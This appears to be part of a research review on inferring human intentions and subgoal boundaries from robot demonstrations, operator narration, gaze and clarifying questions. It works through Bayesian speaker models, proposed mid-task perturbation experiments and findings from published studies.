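Eye movements record attention in a way that people can't easily revise afterwards. *The Validity of the Stimulated Retrospective Think-Aloud Method as Measured by Eye Tracking* (Guan, Lee and colleagues, 2006) used them to test narration that people give while watching a replay of their own actions, much as the EPIC-KITCHENS participants did. People completed simple and complex tasks on a computer while a tracker recorded where they looked. They then watched a recording of the screen, including their clicks, and said what they had been doing.

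People mentioned objects in the order they had looked at them, in both simple and complex tasks. What they said was mostly true, but according to a summary in *Reliability of Self-Reported Awareness Measures Based on Eye Tracking*, 47% of the time they failed to mention things they had looked at. When they had struggled with a task, their accounts became sparse and abstract. Teachers who guided the Sawyer robot also said less when things went wrong, but they were speaking live, while their hands were busy. Evidently, people still say less about difficult moments when they narrate later with nothing else to do.

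A person who doesn't mention an object may have forgotten it, not noticed it, or thought it wasn't worth mentioning. *Reliability of Self-Reported Awareness Measures Based on Eye Tracking* helps a little to separate these explanations, because its participants answered questions about specific objects instead of choosing what to mention. They saw each of 20 web pages for seven seconds and then said whether they had noticed two particular parts of it. Eye tracking showed that they had looked for an average of 0.51 seconds at parts they said they had definitely seen and 0.2 seconds at parts they said they hadn't. Their answers were therefore related to where they had looked, but people who said they hadn't seen a part had often looked at it briefly.

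Both studies test whether people can report what they attended to, which even sceptics of self-report mostly accept, but they provide little evidence about whether people can report their purpose. In the replay study, the recording also prompted people's memory. A person who watches the cursor go from a menu to a search box will mention them in that order even if they remember nothing.

Gaze could still be useful in manual tasks. If the operator looks at the bag's opening just before reaching for the sponge, that suggests a plan to clear the opening more than a habit of picking up the nearest object. This evidence wouldn't be conclusive, since someone who wants to pack the sponge later also has reason to look at the bag.

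### Demonstrators whose plan is on file

ALFRED, the dataset of planner-made demonstrations by Shridhar and colleagues, can't test whether people recover a plan's subgoal boundaries from behavior, because the annotators received videos already cut at those boundaries. Their agreement with each other is therefore no evidence of where they would have divided the task.

The dataset could still support two useful tests. The simpler one is to show new annotators the undivided videos, ask them to mark the steps, and compare their marks with the plan. The other is to swap descriptions between demonstrations that have the same purpose. For each of 2,685 combinations of task, objects and room, the planner produced three demonstrations, starting with the agent and the objects in different random places, so the routes differ. A description that states a subgoal, such as fetching a knife, should remain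 true of the matching step in another demonstration from the same set, but one like "turn right, walk past the sink" usually won't. The share of descriptions that remain true after the swap would measure how much of the labeling is about purposes rather than movements.

Success on either test would be limited evidence about people. Many of the planner's steps end in an obvious change, such as a sliced apple or a closed microwave, so an annotator can find them without thinking about intentions. The planner also has access to every object's location and never searches, hesitates or revises its plan. Failure to recover even these steps would be a serious reason to doubt post-hoc labels, but success wouldn't show how well annotators would do with a person who moves a sponge for reasons that the video doesn't show. And because a planner can't narrate, these tests can't measure whether demonstrators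 describe their own plans accurately.

### Moving the sponge

The teams that collected narrated robot demonstrations, such as Shi and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, don't report checking an operator's words against an independent measure of the operator's plan. Researchers could do this with a fairly simple experiment in which they change the scene mid-task and observe what the operator corrects.

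A subgoal can be thought of as a set of acceptable states. If the subgoal is a clear opening, the sponge may be anywhere except in front of the bag. If the subgoal is to have the sponge ready on the left, only a few places will do. Someone who moves the sponge from one acceptable place to another gives the operator nothing to fix. If the new place isn't acceptable, the operator should do something about it. The two readings of the sponge therefore lead to different predictions:

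| Change | Operator wants a clear opening | Operator wants the sponge ready on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Before the operator reaches for it, the sponge slides from the opening to the far right | Goes straight for the pen | Fetches the sponge and puts it on the left |
| After the operator has put it on the left, the sponge slides to the far right | Carries on with the pen | Brings the sponge back |
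| After the operator has put it on the left, the sponge slides back to the opening | Moves it to the nearest free space | Moves it to the left again |

The third change is informative only if the nearest free space isn't on the left. It also helps show whether an operator notices the changes, because both kinds of operator should react to it. An operator who doesn't react probably missed it, so that person's inaction in the other cases means little. In a simulator, a program could make all three changes at exactly the right moment. On a real table, a magnet under the surface might work.

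An experimenter can predict the behavior in each changed trial from the operator's words, or from the label of a stranger who has seen the video only up to the change. Narration is worth collecting as evidence of intention if the operator's words predict better. Suppose that the operator's words are right in 160 of 200 changed trials and the stranger's labels in 140. The comparison depends on the trials in which only one of them was right. If there were 40 such trials in the operator's favor and 20 in the stranger's, a split at least that uneven would occur between 1% and 2% of the time if the two were equally accurate. An experiment of a few hundred trials could therefore detect an advantage of ten percentage points, at least if the trials come from enough different operators.

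Operators should not narrate on some trials, because saying "clearing the opening" may make them feel bound to act accordingly. The words would then predict the behavior because they shaped it. If operators bring the sponge back equally often with and without narration, talking probably hasn't changed this part of the plan. On some trials, the researchers could also ask operators about their purpose after the change, but by then the operators would know how the trial had gone.

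The biggest difficulty is that a change can alter the plan it is supposed to reveal. An operator who meant to pack the sponge may decide, when it slides out of reach, that it isn't worth the trouble. The changes should therefore be easy to undo and rare, perhaps one trial in 20, or operators will start to guard the sponge. That makes the experiment large, since 200 changed trials would require 4,000 demonstrations. An operator who planned to pack the sponge might also sensibly leave it on the far right until the pen is in the bag. The recording has to continue long enough to show whether the operator returns for it, although a late return is weaker evidence of the original plan.

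The method is also better at identifying what a subgoal is than where one step ends. If the sponge falls from the gripper on the way to the left, every operator will pick it up again, whether they think of grasping and carrying as one step or two. Hesitations may be better evidence of where steps end. An operator who treats grasping and carrying as two steps might slow down briefly after the grasp, although in narrated recordings that pause could just be the operator stopping to speak.

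## Treating narration as uncertain evidence

Words can be as ambiguous as pauses. "Clearing the opening" may report a plan, or it may describe what the table now looks like. Bayes' rule provides a way to combine such evidence without taking any single piece of it as the truth. Let z be a possible decomposition (a list of subgoals with their boundaries), b the recorded behavior and u the words, including when the person said them. Then

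P(z | b, u) ∝ P(z) × P(b | z) × P(u | z, b).

To use the formula, a program computes the product on the right for each candidate decomposition, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1.

The prior P(z) is the probability of the decomposition before anyone looks at this recording. It reflects how often people who do this task divide it that way. Researchers could estimate it from interviews with other operators, or from longer recordings that show what usually happens to the sponge.

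P(b | z) is the probability that someone following that decomposition would have moved this way. A common assumption is that people mostly take efficient routes to their subgoals and sometimes make mistakes. When two decompositions involve the same motion, this factor is the same for both, so it can't distinguish them.

A speaker model gives P(u | z, b), the probability that a person says u given their plan z and the behavior b. It has to include the behavior because people talk about what has just happened as well as what they want. For example, an operator who drops the sponge may say "oops" whatever the plan was.

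Treating a label as ground truth is equivalent to setting this last factor to 1 for the decomposition the label describes and to 0 for all others.

### A simple speaker model

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that at each step, an operator names the plan 20% of the time, describes the visible result 50% of the time and says nothing 30% of the time. Some descriptions of the result sound like plans, because anyone can see that the opening is clear once the sponge has moved. Suppose that one in five descriptions of the result is "clearing the opening" and the rest are "sponge on the left".

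For the sponge and the pen, suppose also that the two purposes are equally common and that the motion fits both equally well. The model then gives these probabilities:

| What the operator says | If clearing the opening | If setting the sponge aside | Chance that the purpose was clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clearing the opening" | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| "Sponge on the left" | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| "This goes in later" | 0% | 20% | 0% |
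| Nothing | 30% | 30% | 50% |

The 30% in the first row is the 20% who name the plan plus a fifth of the 50% who describe the result. The 10% beside it includes only people who describe the result. "Clearing the opening" is therefore three times as likely under the plan it names as under the other, which raises the probability of that plan from 50% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%. Labeling every recording that contains the phrase with that plan would give a quarter of them the wrong purpose.

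In 70% of recordings, the operator says something uninformative or nothing. Someone who used the narration to pick the more probable purpose each time would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% without it. No operator in this example lies or misremembers, but the gain is still small because most of the speech isn't about purpose.

The zero in the table is too low, because one slip of the tongue would permanently rule out the true plan. If 1% of operators who were clearing the opening said "this goes in later" by mistake, the phrase would still leave a 5% chance that the operator was clearing it.

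Silence doesn't help the program distinguish between the plans here because it is equally common under both. That assumption could easily be wrong. Operators who mean to come back for the sponge may mention it more often because putting it down beside the bag would otherwise look odd. If only 10% of them stayed silent, compared with 30% of the others, silence would be as strong a sign of clearing as the phrase itself.

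The same model can help place a boundary once it includes the delay between the start of a step and the operator's words. Suppose the motion suggests that the pen step is equally likely to have begun at second 6 or second 8, and the operator says "now the pen" at second 6.5. If operators speak within a second after starting a step 60% of the time, and one to two seconds before starting it 15% of the time, the earlier boundary has a probability of 60 / (60 + 15) = 80%. These percentages have to match the way the recordings were made. In the bag-packing recordings by Shi and colleagues, operators had to announce each step in advance, so the same words would make second 8 more likely.

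The proposed experiment, in which the sponge moves mid-task, could provide better numbers. Researchers could count what operators with each plan said before the sponge moved, with separate counts for each person because some people talk far more than others.

### Words from someone who saw only the video

The following argument is a derivation from the formula above, not a published finding.

A viewer who labels a recording has no access to the operator's plan except through the behavior. If two operators with different plans produce the same recording, the viewer sees the same video in both cases, so the probability of any given label is the same too. In symbols, P(u | z, b) = P(u | b). That factor no longer depends on the plan, so it cancels, and

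P(z | b, u) = P(z | b).

If the two explanations are equally likely beforehand and the motion doesn't favor either, the probability that the operator was clearing the opening stays at 50%, however confidently the label is worded. It stays at 50% even if ten viewers all write "sets sponge aside to pack later", because their agreement shows only that they interpret the motion the same way.

This holds only if the learner's prior and its model of behavior are already correct. Suppose that 80% of the people who put a sponge in that spot intend to pack it. A learner with no data on packing might start at 50%, and viewers who have packed many bags could correct that estimate through their labels. The learner should then assign 80% probability to that purpose in every recording that looks like this one, labeled or not. No further label from a viewer would help it identify the one operator in five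 who only wanted a clear opening. Post-hoc labels can teach the learner what people usually intend, but they provide no evidence of what this person intended beyond the behavior itself.

The learner must also have all the information the viewer had. A viewer who heard the operator mutter, or who knew what instructions the operator had received, had another source of information about the plan. Even when the viewer had only the video, a label may help in practice by extracting more from b, because people can notice a glance or a hesitation that a program misses.

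Operators who narrate their own videos a week later fall between these cases. Suppose they always state one of the two purposes, remember the true one with probability m, and otherwise guess between the two as a stranger would. When such an operator says "clearing the opening", the probability that this was the purpose is (1 + m)/2, which is 75% for people who remember half the time and 50% for people who never remember. Comparing reasons given immediately with reasons given a week later, as suggested earlier, would provide an estimate of m.

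Unlike narration, step instructions come before the plan and help cause it, so they belong in the prior, which becomes P(z | u).

### Published models that combine actions and words

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat everything a person does around a robot as a choice among options, including options nobody listed. A demonstration is a choice among all possible movements, and an instruction is a choice among all the sentences the person could have used. People are more likely to choose options that lead to what they want:

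P(c | r) ∝ exp(β × expected reward of c),

where r is the reward function that the robot is trying to learn, c is the chosen option and β is larger for people who choose more carefully. For a sentence, the expected reward is the average over all the robot movements that would satisfy it.

Suppose a person can tell a robot either "clear the opening" or "put the sponge on the left", and the table has four free places, only one of them on the left. Someone who wants only a clear opening gets a reward of 1 from either sentence and picks each half the time. Someone who wants the sponge on the left gets 1 from the specific sentence but an average of ¼ from the general one. With β = 2, this person picks the general sentence 18% of the time. Hearing "clear the opening" therefore raises the probability that the person wants only a clear opening from 50% to 73%. The general sentence is informative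 because the person could have used the specific one. Jeon and colleagues give the example of "Do not go into the water", which a robot could obey by never moving, but a person who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so.

Jeon and colleagues' formula for combining several signals multiplies their probabilities, which assumes that the signals are independent once the reward is known. Narration often violates this assumption. An operator may say "sponge on the left" only because the sponge is now on the left, and a program that treated the motion and the sentence as independent would count one event twice. Repetition causes a similar problem. If two plans start out equally likely and "clearing the opening" is three times as likely under one of them, hearing it once would raise that plan's probability to 75%, and hearing it again would raise it to 90%, even if the operator was only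 repeating a habitual phrase. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses a speaker model much like the one in the table above. Its program tracks the actions and words of a person who has a goal and may ask an assistant for help. It assumes that the person has a plan for both themselves and the assistant, and speaks with a fixed probability at each step. To score an utterance, the program simulates the next several steps of a candidate plan and keeps the noteworthy actions. The model speaker mentions a few of these at random, and a language model estimates how likely a person would be to express them in the words of that utterance.

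The researchers tested the program on 30 problems in a grid puzzle, where the goal is one of four gems behind locked doors, and on 25 problems in a simulated home. The table shows the average probability that the program assigned to the person's true goal.

| Evidence used | Puzzle | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.63 |

The corresponding figure for 100 people who judged the puzzle problems was 0.67. In one of the household problems, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to work out that the person needs three of each. The request doesn't include a number, and the plates alone don't show that the person wants help with cutlery.

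These results are good evidence that words and actions can resolve each other's ambiguities. However, the gain may be smaller in ordinary speech, because the researchers wrote the problems to include ambiguous requests. The program infers a goal and a plan of action, but not where one subtask ends and the next begins.

Its model speaker is also simpler than a real demonstrator. It talks only about planned actions, so the model cannot account for descriptions of results, slips of the tongue or thinking aloud. One teacher in the study by Ramaraj and colleagues built a blue wall, scattered the blocks across the table and said "This is not a blue wall" to give a negative example. A program that read every sentence as part of a building plan could not interpret this. The model speaker is also equally likely to talk whatever the plan is, so silence never counts as evidence.

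Zhi-Xuan and colleagues caution that an idle assistant should not conclude that the person's goal requires no help, since the idleness was the assistant's own doing. Likewise, pauses that the recording procedure forces on an operator are not evidence of where the operator would divide the task.

Newer systems use language models for more of the calculation. *AutoToM* (2025) uses one to estimate each conditional probability in a Bayesian model of another person's mind. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot helps a person build something without knowing the target. For each possible target, a language model generates actions that a builder would plausibly take. The program compares these with what the person did, and updates its beliefs about the target as the person places or removes pieces and sends messages.

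Hwang and colleagues use a language model to complete vague instructions such as "Stay away". The model receives the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points, and infers which fuller instruction would explain the difference. When several instructions would explain it, the method keeps them all as extra training examples. A Bayesian treatment would instead weight them by their probability. The full method did up to 15% better than earlier reward-learning methods that use language, with up to 4.7 times less data.

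Language models make it practical to estimate P(u | z, b) for free-form speech, which would be very hard by hand. But their estimates reflect how people write about tasks, and an operator on their fortieth bag may talk quite differently, so the estimates would need to be checked against speech from operators whose plans are known by other means.

### Asking about an ambiguous demonstration

When the probabilities remain close to even, a robot can ask the person. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, using a robot that helps someone cook an unknown dish. The robot watches what the person does, considers stated preferences such as "a quick Italian dinner", and can ask, for example, whether they want red or white sauce.

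In 967 simulated sessions, the robot's best guess at the dish was right 57.5% of the time when it asked no questions. This was barely better than the 56.7% of an earlier method that used only dialogue, but the robot took far fewer unhelpful steps (4.9 per session, compared with 13.4). When it asked an average of about two questions per session, its best guess was right 75% to 79% of the time, depending on the language model. The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, so real cooks' answers would probably help less.

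The robot asks when its uncertainty exceeds the penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after a question and then declines. It measures uncertainty as entropy, which for two possible purposes is 1 bit when they are equally probable and 0.81 bits when one has a probability of 75%. If the penalty is 0.9 bits, the robot would ask an operator who had silently moved the sponge but not one who had said "clearing the opening". A sensible addition would be to check whether the answer matters. If the sponge will always start in front of the bag, the robot can move it to the left under either purpose without asking.

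*APPINITE* (Li, Labutov and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that asks users about ambiguous demonstrations on a phone. A user teaches it to book a restaurant by tapping on one in a list. The tap doesn't show whether the user wanted that particular restaurant, the second result, the closest place or the cheapest steakhouse, and each would lead to a different choice tomorrow. When several descriptions fit the tap, the system holds it back to keep the list on the screen and asks the user to say what they meant in their own words. If the user's description matches two restaurants, the system highlights both and asks what else distinguishes the right one.

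The researchers first had 45 online workers narrate similar tasks and discarded 32% of the responses as irrelevant or careless. Some workers had been told only to be helpful in case the data changed, and 88% of their remaining descriptions explained the intention in a way that would carry over to new data. The figure was 100% for workers who had also received detailed guidance and examples. So telling people what their words are for may be enough to get them to state purposes. But the workers knew that someone would use their explanations to generalize, and they may have come up with a reason for that purpose.

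In a test of the finished system, six people each completed 20 ambiguous tasks, and the system correctly interpreted the intended description on the first try in 106 of 120 cases. The experimenter had pointed to the feature each person was supposed to have in mind. The test therefore shows that people can express an intention they were given and that the system can usually interpret it, but it did not examine whether people can report an intention of their own.

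Answers to follow-up questions can also be vague. *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations* (2019) found that people often use unclear concepts when instructing a system, especially when stating conditions. The system may therefore need to ask another question to clarify an answer.

### Suggested groupings

The tire-changing robot of Mohseni-Kabir and colleagues uses narration to find the individual steps, and it also asks how to group them into larger tasks, using two rules to choose its questions. If two consecutive steps involve the same object and the robot is still holding it between them, the robot suggests grouping the steps, as in "Should I group pick up nut and screw nut into a new task?" If the person agrees, it asks them to name the new task. If a person does something to one of several similar parts, such as the three studs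 of a wheel hub, the robot asks whether they will repeat it on the others.

The researchers tested the suggestions with 32 people who taught a simulated robot to rotate a car's tires. The robot made suggestions to 17 of them and none to the other 15. People who received suggestions used fewer commands and produced task descriptions with more named subtasks. Those who accepted more suggestions also had more named subtasks.

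That last result is partly true by definition, since each accepted grouping creates a named subtask. The study measured quality by the number of subtasks, counting only task descriptions that put the tires in the right places. The researchers chose this measure because named subtasks make a complex task easier to discuss and reuse, which is reasonable if the aim is a convenient description. But the study didn't compare the groupings with any plan people had before the robot asked, so we can't tell whether people already had these subtasks in mind or adopted the robot's.

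Under the speaker model, a yes is weaker evidence when people readily agree to suggestions. Suppose, for illustration, that half the participants already thought of picking up and screwing on a nut as one task. If the robot suggests this grouping and 95% of them accept it, but so do 60% of the others because it sounds sensible, a yes raises the probability that a person already had the grouping in mind only from 50% to 61%. A no is much more informative and lowers it to 11%. Suppose the robot instead asks "How would you group these steps, if at all?" and the grouping is mentioned by 60% of the people who had it in mind and 5% of the others. Mentioning it would then raise the probability to 92%. The open question misses more existing groupings, but the ones it finds are more likely to be the person's own.

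Researchers could measure this willingness by mixing in arbitrary suggestions, such as grouping the last nut of one wheel with the first nut of the next. If people accept these nearly as often as the natural ones, their agreement is weak evidence of how they think of the task. Researchers could also ask some participants to write down their own groupings before seeing any suggestions.

### Leading questions and neutral ones

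Questions can also change the demonstrations that follow. In a study in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a mug. All of them knew the mug had to stay upright, close to the table, and away from people and electronics. In one condition, the robot named the feature it was unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop. Participants then overwhelmingly reported emphasizing that feature, and their demonstrations became more variable in the features the robot hadn't named.

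This shift can help the learning method if the method accounts for it. The new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the named feature was given extra weight, but made it worse by 0.017 when it wasn't. The shift is a problem for a study of intention, because an operator who has just heard "How should I handle the opening?" will probably pay more attention to the opening on the next bag. That recording is therefore poor evidence of how they would have packed the bag otherwise.

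The wording matters most when a robot asks people to confirm its own guess. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) describes a strategy in which the robot proposes its preferred candidate and moves on to the next only if the person says no. This is an efficient way to find out which cup someone wants, because the person knows the answer and will correct a wrong guess. But people who don't clearly remember why they moved a sponge are more likely to accept the first reason the robot suggests.

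Offering alternatives is more balanced. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), for example, instructs a language model to present the available options clearly in its clarifying question. But a list of options leaves out any purpose its author didn't think of and implies that one of the options must be right.

Mohan and Laird, in *Learning Goal-Oriented Hierarchical Tasks from Situated Interactive Instruction*, use a more open question. When their robot is told to store a red cylinder and hasn't learned how, it asks "What is the goal of the task?" The instructor replies that the cylinder should be in the pantry and the pantry should be closed. The robot saves this as a description of the final state, looks for a way to reach it, and asks for the next action only when it can't find one. The instructor therefore supplies the goal in terms that a robot can check. Asking this question assumes that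 there is a goal, which is safe for a command but not for every movement in a demonstration.

For the sponge, the options might be:

| Question | Main risk |
|---|---|
| "Were you clearing the opening?" | People agree with a purpose they never had |
| "Were you clearing the opening, setting the sponge aside for later, or neither?" | People pick a purpose they hadn't considered, or the list omits the real one |
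| "What, if anything, did you want to be true after that step?" | Answers are vague or describe only the visible result |

Open questions are also harder to answer. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) point out in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* that a question that is very informative in theory can still get wrong or uncertain answers because people find it difficult. Their robot therefore chooses questions based on ease of answering as well as expected information. A reasonable compromise is to ask the open question first and offer the alternatives, in random order, only if the answer fits more than one purpose.

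How much a leading question matters depends on what the answer is for. If a kitchen robot asks which sauce a person wants now, it makes no difference whether the person decides on red only when asked. But an answer made up on the spot is an error when collecting evidence of intended decompositions, because the aim is to learn what the operator wanted before the question. For this use, the speaker model has to include the question q, so its last factor becomes P(u | z, b, q), and the dataset has to store each question's exact wording and time along with the answer. It is also safer to question operators after the recording ends, while they still remember what they intended, and to leave some unquestioned so that their later demonstrations can serve as a comparison.
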